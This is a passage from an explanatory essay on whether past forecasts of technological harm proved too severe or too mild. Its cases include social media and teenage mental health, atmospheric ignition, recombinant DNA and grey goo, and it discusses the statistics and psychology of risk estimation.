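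The Melbourne result makes it harder to attribute the whole link to unhappy teenagers going online, since the heavier use came first. It also limits Haidt's claim. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of American high-school students reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021. Even if every student had moved from under one hour of social media a day to over two, and the Melbourne difference were entirely causal, the change would account for 6 of those 14 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because the questionnaires differed and the calculation leaves out any effect on a whole group. It suggests that social media could be an important cause of the rise but probably not the only large one.

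More recently, Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) conclude in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* that the evidence does not support explaining harm by screen time alone, and that risk depends more on a teenager's vulnerability, the content they see and compulsive use than on hours. If so, the average effect may be small because a minority suffers serious harm while most are unaffected or benefit.

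### Verdicts, settlements and age limits

Courts and governments have acted while researchers still disagree. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was "a substantial factor" in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has appealed, and Google said it would. The same week, a New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta in a case that, according to Claims Journal (2026), concerned its failure to protect children from online predators.

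The Los Angeles jurors ruled on one woman's case. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause, and a civil jury only has to find it more likely than not. The jurors could have been right or wrong about her whether the average effect on teenagers was zero or large. Lawyers also pick strong cases to try first, so early plaintiffs are unlikely to be typical users.

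A settlement is even less informative about harm, because it mainly reflects what each side feared losing. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Nearly a third of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety measures and paying as much themselves (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). That condition is unrelated to how much harm Meta caused. In October Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, so that jury never reached a verdict (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

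In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions and seven had put bans into effect. A government can reasonably restrict a product before scientists agree about its harm, and it can also restrict a harmless one, so the rapid increase in laws doesn't show that the harm from social media grew at the same rate.

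A law can still produce evidence if researchers measure people before and after it takes effect. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to study the Australian ban this way. So far the ban has changed too little to be a good test. eSafety, the Australian regulator, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months, but the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. If the 4.4% of children who stopped each gained the full benefit implied by the Melbourne study, the share of children with high depressive symptoms would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, too little to detect reliably even in eSafety's study of more than 4,000 children and families. If researchers find no improvement in mental health over this period, that will be only weak evidence that social media is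 harmless.

### Radio addiction and the cycle of panics

In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She likened these children to alcoholics and found that they were more nervous, slept worse and had poorer general health than the other children. Orben (2020) uses the case in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* to explain why such fears keep returning.

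In Orben's account, a new medium spreads quickly, takes up children's time and arrives alongside some worrying social trend. Politicians gain attention by promising to act, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little general theory of how media affect people, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the medium harms all children. They gradually move on to asking which children it harms, through what content and in what circumstances. Before they finish, another medium appears, the public loses interest in the old one, and research starts over. Psychologists asked much the same questions about radio, comics, television, video games and social media.

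The argument over social media has followed this course closely. Orben and Przybylski's critics shifted the focus from screen use in general to girls' use of social media, and Lim and colleagues have shifted it from hours of use to content and users' vulnerability. Public concern is also spreading to AI companions.

The disappearance of a fear is poor evidence that the danger was absent, so if the fear of social media fades as the fear of radio did, its fading will not show that the fear was mistaken. Orben says that evidence did not calm the public in any of her cases, and that the public moved on to another technology. No long study of Preston's radio listeners ever clearly refuted her claims, but people stopped asking about them.

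Radio also did terrible harm, though not the harm that worried American parents. The violence that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to radio in Rwanda was far worse than nervousness in children, and a critic who dismissed every fear of radio because of Preston would have missed it. The comparison with social media also fails because strangers could not use radio to message a particular child or collect photographs for blackmail, so the harmlessness of radio dramas is little guide to the risk of sextortion. The comparison is most useful for judging general claims, such as that a medium addicts or depresses the average child. People have made these claims about nearly every medium and have usually failed to prove them.

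### Scoring under a low and a high estimate

When researchers disagree about the harm, a forecast can be scored against both the lowest and the highest defensible estimates. For social media, the low estimate includes only harm that good evidence shows it caused. The high estimate treats associations as causal and accepts people's reports of their own experiences.

| Early fear | Low estimate | High estimate | Score on low | Score on high |
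|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory strangers | Grave crimes against a small minority | About 14% of Australians aged 10 to 15 have experienced grooming behaviour | Too severe | Roughly right about size, partly misdirected |
| Loss of privacy | Mass collection of data, with few provable losses | The collection itself harmed most users | Right in kind, too severe in size | Roughly right |
| Damaged attention | No lasting effect | Modestly more attention problems in heavy users | Too severe so far | Too severe so far |
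| Worse mental health, which few people feared before 2010 | Little average effect | 6 more in 100 heavy users with high depressive symptoms | Little to miss | Missed harm |

The grooming figure comes from a survey for the Australian government, cited in *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). It covers a much wider range of behaviour than the assaults parents feared in 2006, so it makes their forecast look more accurate than a count of assaults alone would.

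On either estimate, critics who feared for privacy were right about the kind of harm. In 2018 Facebook admitted that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, might have obtained data on up to 87 million users, mostly through a quiz their friends had taken. Barnes was right that outsiders would collect what people shared, although she was writing about what teenagers published themselves. Greenfield's forecast about attention is the only one that scores the same under both estimates. A 2018 study in *JAMA* followed about 2,600 Californian teenagers for two years and found that symptoms of attention deficit were modestly more common among heavy users of digital media, a much milder effect than the infantilised population she forecast. Her forecast was for the middle of the century, so it could still come true.

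How the predicted harm to mental health compares with the actual harm depends almost entirely on which estimate of the actual harm is used. Anyone who cites social media as proof that critics panic, or that they were too complacent, has therefore already taken a side in the dispute between Haidt and Odgers.

The fear of predators also led to some poorly targeted measures. By February 2009 MySpace had removed about 90,000 registered sex offenders. That may have protected some children, but it would not have stopped the sextortion gangs of the 2020s, many of which operate from West Africa and Southeast Asia and whose members are not on American registers. Preventing strangers from messaging children would have worked against both registered offenders and these gangs.

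## Learning from worst cases that have not happened: atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA and nanotechnology

No bomb has ignited the atmosphere, and no laboratory germ has spread cancer. Researchers therefore have no victims of these disasters to survey, whereas those who study social media can survey unhappy teenagers.

A feared catastrophe may not have happened because it was impossible, because it was unlikely, or because people prevented it. An unlikely catastrophe may still happen if people do the same thing more often, and a prevented one may happen if they drop their precautions. Atmospheric ignition was impossible, most of the dangers that biologists feared from recombinant DNA were probably unlikely, and the phase-out of CFCs is the clearest case of prevention. Nanotechnology fits none of these categories, because nobody built the machines that were forecast.

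### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could then heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton treated the danger as a main argument for giving the bomb's designers a separate place to work.

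Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, soon calculated that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. The best-known written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. It compares how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it.

Two fusing nitrogen nuclei release at most 17.7 million electronvolts, mainly as fast-moving fragments that heat the surrounding nuclei and electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the air and carry energy away instead of heating the next layer of air. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays remove it. Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

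Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that the nuclei fuse about as easily as their size allows. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, according to a note by the historian Alex Wellerstein in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. It fell that low only at tens of billions of degrees. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at roughly a million degrees.

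The 1946 report ended with a request for further work, because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed in the report. In 1979, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The oceans would need to contain twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, and the bomb would have to be about 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

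### Three in a million

In a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes her wording. Many accounts repeat her figure of three in a million as the physicists' estimate, but it was the highest chance Compton would accept. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

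No one is likely to have calculated such a probability. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Compton's quotations in the published interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. But Compton lived for three years after it was published and never disputed it. Bethe insisted in 1976 that there had never been a probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had not seen the calculations.

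The 1946 report gives a ratio of energies, which nobody can convert into a probability. Any probability has to come from doubt about the calculation itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If Bethe's argument was sound, the first term is zero. For the second, suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe follows if it is. The total is then one in a million, close to Compton's limit. Compton, who had not checked the physics, could therefore reasonably keep a small doubt even if Bethe was right.

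Bomb designers did make serious mistakes. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had overlooked reactions involving lithium-7 in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virologist Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz abandoned the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other biologists asked their colleagues to suspend work that would give bacteria new resistance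 genes or link animal virus genes to bacterial DNA.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed four levels of containment:

| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
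| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the host more dangerous | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | A significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, low-pressure rooms, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | A potentially severe hazard to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

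They also wanted scientists to put off some experiments, including copying toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous germs. They gave no probabilities and thought many hazards might turn out "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and began relaxing them in late 1978. By then biologists had discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria seemed to lack the machinery to process introns, so a bacterium that picked up an animal gene probably could not use it.

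If the rules had been preventing a disaster, relaxing them should have led to epidemics or cancers as the experiments became routine. None followed, so most of the feared hazards were probably unlikely from the start. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks" but had been sensible to be careful without data. This evidence does not extend to the most dangerous germs, because laboratories still handle them under strict containment, and nobody can say how much of the safety record for those germs is due to the precautions.

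### The fiftieth anniversary

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025, 50 years after the original conference. Greenfieldboyce reported in *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (2025) that the 1975 safeguards were still basically in place, though this is truer of the general scheme than of the original restrictions. Alex Capron, who had attended in 1975, remembered that the participants were mostly excited about the research, although concern about its dangers had brought them there. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan biologist, thought it had been appropriate for experts to handle the matter when very few people did such work. He told Michigan Public in *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that researchers should no longer decide alone.

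Critics objected to the original meeting's narrow scope. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had opened it by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that the tradition of scientists regulating themselves had eventually led to "reactive distrust". An attendee writing for GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, complained that most people at the 2025 meeting also worked in biotechnology. According to Inf'OGM, another critical group, the participants produced no joint statement.

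Some of those present discussed a new worst case, *mirror life*, meaning cells built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such cells might escape the immune system, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had joined a call for a moratorium on them. She said mirror life differed from the work of 1975, which combined parts of existing organisms. Fifty years of safe recombinant DNA research are therefore weak evidence that mirror life would be safe.

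### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one assembler and all its copies each replicated every 1,000 seconds, there would be about 69 billion after ten hours. Drexler calculated that in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material. He warned that tough machines able to feed on almost anything could reduce living things to dust, a danger he called the "gray goo problem".

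In 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this worst case to a wider public in a *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers would quite likely come within twenty years, and urged scientists to give up research that was too dangerous.

Four years later Drexler revised his view. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing at the molecular scale does not require free-roaming, self-copying machines. A factory could hold its tools in place and depend on supplied materials and instructions, so that no part could copy itself if it got loose. Somebody would have to build grey goo on purpose, which would be difficult. They considered deliberate misuse, such as making new weapons, more dangerous than an accident.

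Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, and nobody has since. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible because mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that enzymes build molecules without such fingers. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do. Most public money for nanotechnology went to new materials, electronics and medicine, so few people were trying to build an assembler.

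Joy claimed that assemblers would probably come within twenty years and that they could then destroy life on Earth. The first claim was wrong, and nobody has tested the second. The fear of atmospheric ignition was tested, because people built and exploded the bombs and the atmosphere did not ignite. Biology and physics still give reasons to doubt the most extreme version of grey goo. Bacteria already copy themselves and compete for food everywhere, and they have not consumed the biosphere. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 that machines eating the biosphere would give off so much heat that they would have to take about twenty months to avoid warming the planet noticeably. The forty years since 1986 without such a disaster do not strengthen these arguments, because nobody has built an assembler.

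### The rule of three

When people have taken a risk many times without disaster, statisticians can estimate how large it might still be. If an event has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the event's probability per trial, which is known as the *rule of three*.

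Countries have exploded roughly 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere without igniting it. By the rule of three, this record alone still allows a chance of ignition as high as 0.6% per explosion, which is 2,000 times Compton's limit. Physics justifies the confidence that bombs cannot ignite the air. The explosions were also not equivalent trials. A larger bomb heats more air, so the 50-megaton Soviet test in 1961 was more informative than hundreds of small ones.

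For a risk that people run continuously, each year can count as a trial. Eighty years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 3/80, or nearly 4% a year. Smaller risks could easily have stayed hidden:

| True risk per year | Chance of 80 years without the event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a technology is perfectly safe and that it carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster each year. After eighty years without a disaster, their probability that it is dangerous should fall only from 50% to 48%. By the statistical rule of three, it would take 3,000 such years to bring the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk down to 1 in 1,000, and a yearly risk of that size adds up to almost 10% over a century. Both calculations also assume that the risk stays constant, which is rarely true of a technology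 that people keep making more powerful. For grey goo, the number of trials is zero, so the rule gives no bound.

### Survivors and their records

Since nobody survives to record their own extinction, every civilisation that checks its history will find that it has survived, however dangerous that history was. This is called an *observer-selection effect*.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised the problem in 2005 in relation to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Some people feared that its collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the planet, or change the state of empty space and destroy everything in it. Physicists had replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Earth, Moon and stars survive. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe, since observers would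 find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Ord and colleagues point out that the collider had by then run for five years, relying on a flawed safety report.

The two researchers corrected the argument with the Earth's age. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would have appeared early in the universe's history, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. On this basis, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues caution that the result depends on a complex model of when planets formed.

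The objection applies in full only to events that leave no observers. The absence of lesser disasters is still ordinary evidence, and so is the Moon's survival, since people could have watched it disappear.

Even for extinction, philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. If 1,000 civilisations face no danger and another 1,000 face one that destroys half of them, two-thirds of the survivors belong to the safe group. A survivor that does not know its group therefore has some reason to feel safer, even though all the survivors have the same clean record. The argument against counting survival as evidence is stronger if every civilisation faces the same unknown danger, because the survivors would then have clean records whether the danger was large or small.

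The dispute matters little for small risks. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, eighty years of survival changed the estimate by only two percentage points. With a risk of 1 in 20 a year, the same record would ordinarily be strong evidence of safety, so the objection matters a great deal. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against smaller and more common disasters, as critics did with reactor accidents, because people survive those and can count them.

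## Testing whether forecasters lean towards too much or too little harm

If forecasters usually erred in the same direction, readers could correct for it in new forecasts. The share of warnings that proved false can't show whether they did, because it varies with the counting rules, from 42% under Mazur's to 4.5% under Hansen and Tickner's. Comparing individual forecasts with what happened, one part at a time, is more useful.

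### Fourteen forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Forecaster | Size | Kind | Route | Date | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere ignites (1942) | Bomb physicists | Too severe | Did not occur | Wrong | Did not occur | Very high |
| 600,000 air-raid deaths in 60 days (1937) | British officials | Too severe | Partly right | Right | Too early | High |
| 3 to 4 million psychiatric casualties (1938) | Mental health specialists | Too severe | Wrong | Wrong | Did not occur | Fairly high |
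| Germs or cancers from recombinant DNA (1974) | Biologists | Too severe | Did not occur | Probably wrong | None given | Fairly high |
| One core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (1975) | Engineers working for US regulators | Too mild | Right | Partly right | None given | Moderate |
| 16.5% of ozone lost if CFC use continued (1979) | US National Academy of Sciences | Too mild | Right | Partly right | Too late | Moderate |
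| Derivatives spread a financial crisis (1994) | Congress's auditors | Roughly right | Right | Partly right | None given | Moderate |
| Derivatives make finance more resilient (2002) | Alan Greenspan | Too mild | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Fairly high |
| Internet collapses in 1996 (1995) | Bob Metcalfe | Too severe | Partly right | Partly right | Did not occur | High |
| "Electronic Pearl Harbor" (1990s) | Security consultants and officials | Too severe | Partly right | Partly right | None given | Moderate |
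| Year 2000 bug causes general collapse (1997–99) | Some economists and commentators | Too severe | Partly right | Partly right | Did not occur | High |
| Self-copying machines that could destroy life (2000) | Bill Joy | Untested | Untested | Untested | Too early | High on date only |
| Strangers prey on children through social networks (2006) | Parents and politicians | Too severe on the low estimate | Partly right | Partly right | None given | Low |
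| Social networks infantilise minds by mid-century (2009) | Susan Greenfield | Too severe so far | Unresolved | Unresolved | Not yet due | Low |

Nine forecasts overstated the size of the harm, three understated it, one was roughly right and one is untested. If each of the twelve errors had been equally likely to go either way, nine or more would have been overstatements about 7% of the time. That would be only modest evidence of a lean even in a random sample, and these cases were not chosen at random. They are famous, some because the forecast was so badly wrong. Most of the forecasts also describe worst cases, which should usually be worse than what actually happens. The table has no separate rows for harms that nobody forecast, such as the Antarctic ozone hole. A table compiled this way would probably contain more overstatements than understatements even if forecasters had no bias.

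Forecasts that got the kind of harm wrong can't be classed as too high or too low, but several made a similar mistake. British air-raid planners, reactor engineers and security consultants all overestimated sudden destruction and underestimated less dramatic losses that affected far more people, such as lost homes and online fraud.

Forecasters who were partly right about how the harm would happen had usually found a real weakness but missed an important step, such as the reactions on polar clouds or the fall in house prices. The forecast dates were not clearly skewed towards too early or too late. Severe ozone loss came earlier than expected and molecular machines have not arrived, but six of the fourteen forecasts gave no date.

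### Fault trees with missing branches

Experiments can show more about causes, because researchers decide what each person sees. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the kind of diagram that the reactor engineers had used to list the ways a safety system could fail. The diagram in the study listed reasons a car might not start. One group of students saw six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each.

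Other students saw a diagram with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned them that the list was probably incomplete. If they had allowed for the missing causes, their figure for "all other problems" would have risen by the share that the first group had given to those branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, including those for professional car mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

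| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full list | "Other" needed with the short list | "Other" actually given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The researchers' description of the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people is a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics in the two groups, and they still left out more than half of the missing share. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found in later experiments that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

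Part of the result has more innocent explanations. People may reasonably assume that the diagram included the main causes, or they may file a faulty starter under "battery" if they see no better place for it. But in another experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also estimated a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start, which filing faults under different headings would not explain.

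Listing more causes can raise estimates of risk. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. *Support Theory* (1994) generalises this finding: people judge an event more probable when it is broken down into specific possibilities. An engineer who forgets a cause will therefore tend to underestimate the total risk, while a critic who divides one danger into ten may overestimate it.

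Engineers have often overlooked causes of harm. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses rose.

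Experts also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of including the answer, but all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers thought, and their errors independent, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. Such overconfidence makes forecasts wrong more often, but not consistently too high or too low.

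Forecasters who overlook something will underestimate harm only if what they overlooked would increase it. The Air Staff assumed a fixed casualty rate and did not account for people fleeing bombed cities, which made its forecast too severe.

### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Scientists may also forecast too little harm because they value restraint. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that this restraint leads scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call the result "erring on the side of least drama".

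Their main evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than any model in the IPCC's 2007 report had simulated. As of 2009, no IPCC projection had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

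The 2007 report also projected a rise in sea level of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were already known to be changing faster than the models could explain, but the report left out any future acceleration in ice flow because there was no reliable way to calculate it. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Brysse and colleagues suggest that the need for consensus may make committees more cautious than their members.

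Scientists also had reason to fear ridicule. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds needed for a hole did not form, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, a hole opened over the Arctic. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic hole, told Brysse's team that many climate scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in IPCC reports.

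The evidence for a general bias is weaker than these examples suggest. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite cover only a few quantities, and several use much the same measurements, so sea level counts more than once. The IPCC's first report overestimated the rise in both temperature and sea level, as the paper acknowledges, and its later temperature forecasts were about right. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report said that leaving out the acceleration of the ice was the best judgement they could make at the time. A lack of good models would explain that decision even if they had no fear of seeming dramatic. In a review for Science Feedback, the Harvard climate researcher Alexis Berg rejected a newspaper article's claim that his field had badly underestimated warming. He said climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

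Many climate predictions made outside these official assessments have been much less restrained. Among 79 predictions of climate apocalypse, those made before 2000 put it an average of 22 years away, and those made later 21 years. None has come true, though many are not yet due.

Scientists do not always avoid dramatic warnings. In 1974, biologists called for a pause in recombinant DNA research, although they had no evidence that it had harmed anyone. Scientists may be most reluctant to give such warnings when they have to publish an agreed number, and less reluctant when they are deciding whether an experiment is safe to begin.

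### Technologies that people did not grow up with

For *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler surveyed 1,500 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population, in December 2019. They gave each person a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which were contributing to a decline in young people, and which the person had experienced while growing up.

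Social media was the most common choice, at 73%. Only 5% chose radio, which had worried many parents in the 1940s, and 2% chose novels. People were 56% more likely to call something corrupting if they had not grown up with it. For example, 17% of people who had grown up without heavy metal thought it corrupting, compared with 10% of those who had grown up with it. The overall difference remained when the researchers allowed for age.

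Protzko and Schooler did not examine whether any of the technologies was harmful, so their survey can't show which group was right. People who grew up with a technology may fear it too little, perhaps because they would rather not think it had corrupted them. The survey also told participants that children appeared to be in decline and asked for the causes, so it is better evidence of what people blame than of how many are worried. The effect is also fairly small in absolute terms, since 66% of those who had grown up with social media blamed it too.

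People do not fear everything new. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, remembers looking at his toes through an X-ray machine in a shoe shop as a child in the 1940s. In 1944 doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays, a treatment later found to cause thyroid cancer. Between 1917 and 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium, shaping their brushes with their tongues. By 1931 eighteen had died. In the following decades, trucks sprayed clouds of DDT over neighbourhoods, and most residents did not mind. The adults involved feared these uses of radiation and DDT too little, even though they had not grown up with them. People may be quicker to fear new things that change how children behave than those that might slowly poison them.

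### Vivid dangers and detailed stories

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember or imagine it, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how often 41 causes of death occurred in the United States. Participants overestimated rare causes such as tornadoes and botulism and underestimated common ones such as diabetes and stroke. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 15 times as many. Telling participants to avoid these biases did not improve their estimates.

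A study of two American newspapers found similar distortions. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as murder, but the papers carried about three times as many articles about murder as about disease. The estimates followed the newspaper coverage closely, though this doesn't prove the coverage caused them, because editors also print what readers already care about.

Availability can therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate harm. They tend to overestimate dramatic dangers and underestimate those that kill people one at a time and attract little attention. They may also underestimate a disaster larger than any they remember. In a 1962 study of American flood plains, residents treated the last big flood as roughly the worst that could happen.

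Added detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, and people who judge otherwise commit the *conjunction fallacy*. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although an invasion of Poland is only one of the events that could have led to a suspension.

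Wong, Cheng and Feldman repeated a related experiment with 1,032 people, using two personality sketches instead of political forecasts. They found support for the conjunction effect with one sketch but not the other, so the effect seems real but dependent on the story.

Forecasters can easily overestimate how likely a detailed story is while underestimating the total risk. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only a 33% chance of coming true. If ten unrelated accidents each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 40%. The story usually seems more convincing, because each step sounds probable and ten accidents are hard to picture at once. A government could then spend heavily to prevent one imagined attack and still worry too little about disasters in general.

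### What forecasters stand to gain

Forecasters may also be wrong because an error pays. Each group's incentives suggest which way it should lean, but there are exceptions in every case:

| Group | Main incentives | Expected error | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors and sellers | Sales and reputation | Too little harm | CFC makers urged governments to wait | Biologists suspended some of their own recombinant DNA work |
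| Regulators and officials | Avoiding blame for disasters, but also for needless rules | Either, depending on which blame they fear more | Officials feared blame for an unprepared Britain in the 1930s | Congress's auditors warned about derivatives without power to regulate them |
| Campaigners | Attention and support | Too much harm | Groups presented teenagers' approaches to each other as a danger from predators | Some chemicals were harmful at lower doses than Rachel Carson warned |
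| Journalists | An audience | Too much sudden harm, too little slow harm | Time's "Cyberporn" cover | Aela Callan warned Facebook about Myanmar in 2013 |
| Insurers | Winning business without paying out more than they collect | Small errors where records are good, too little harm in a new market | AIG sold protection on mortgage securities too cheaply | Lloyd's published a very severe blackout scenario |

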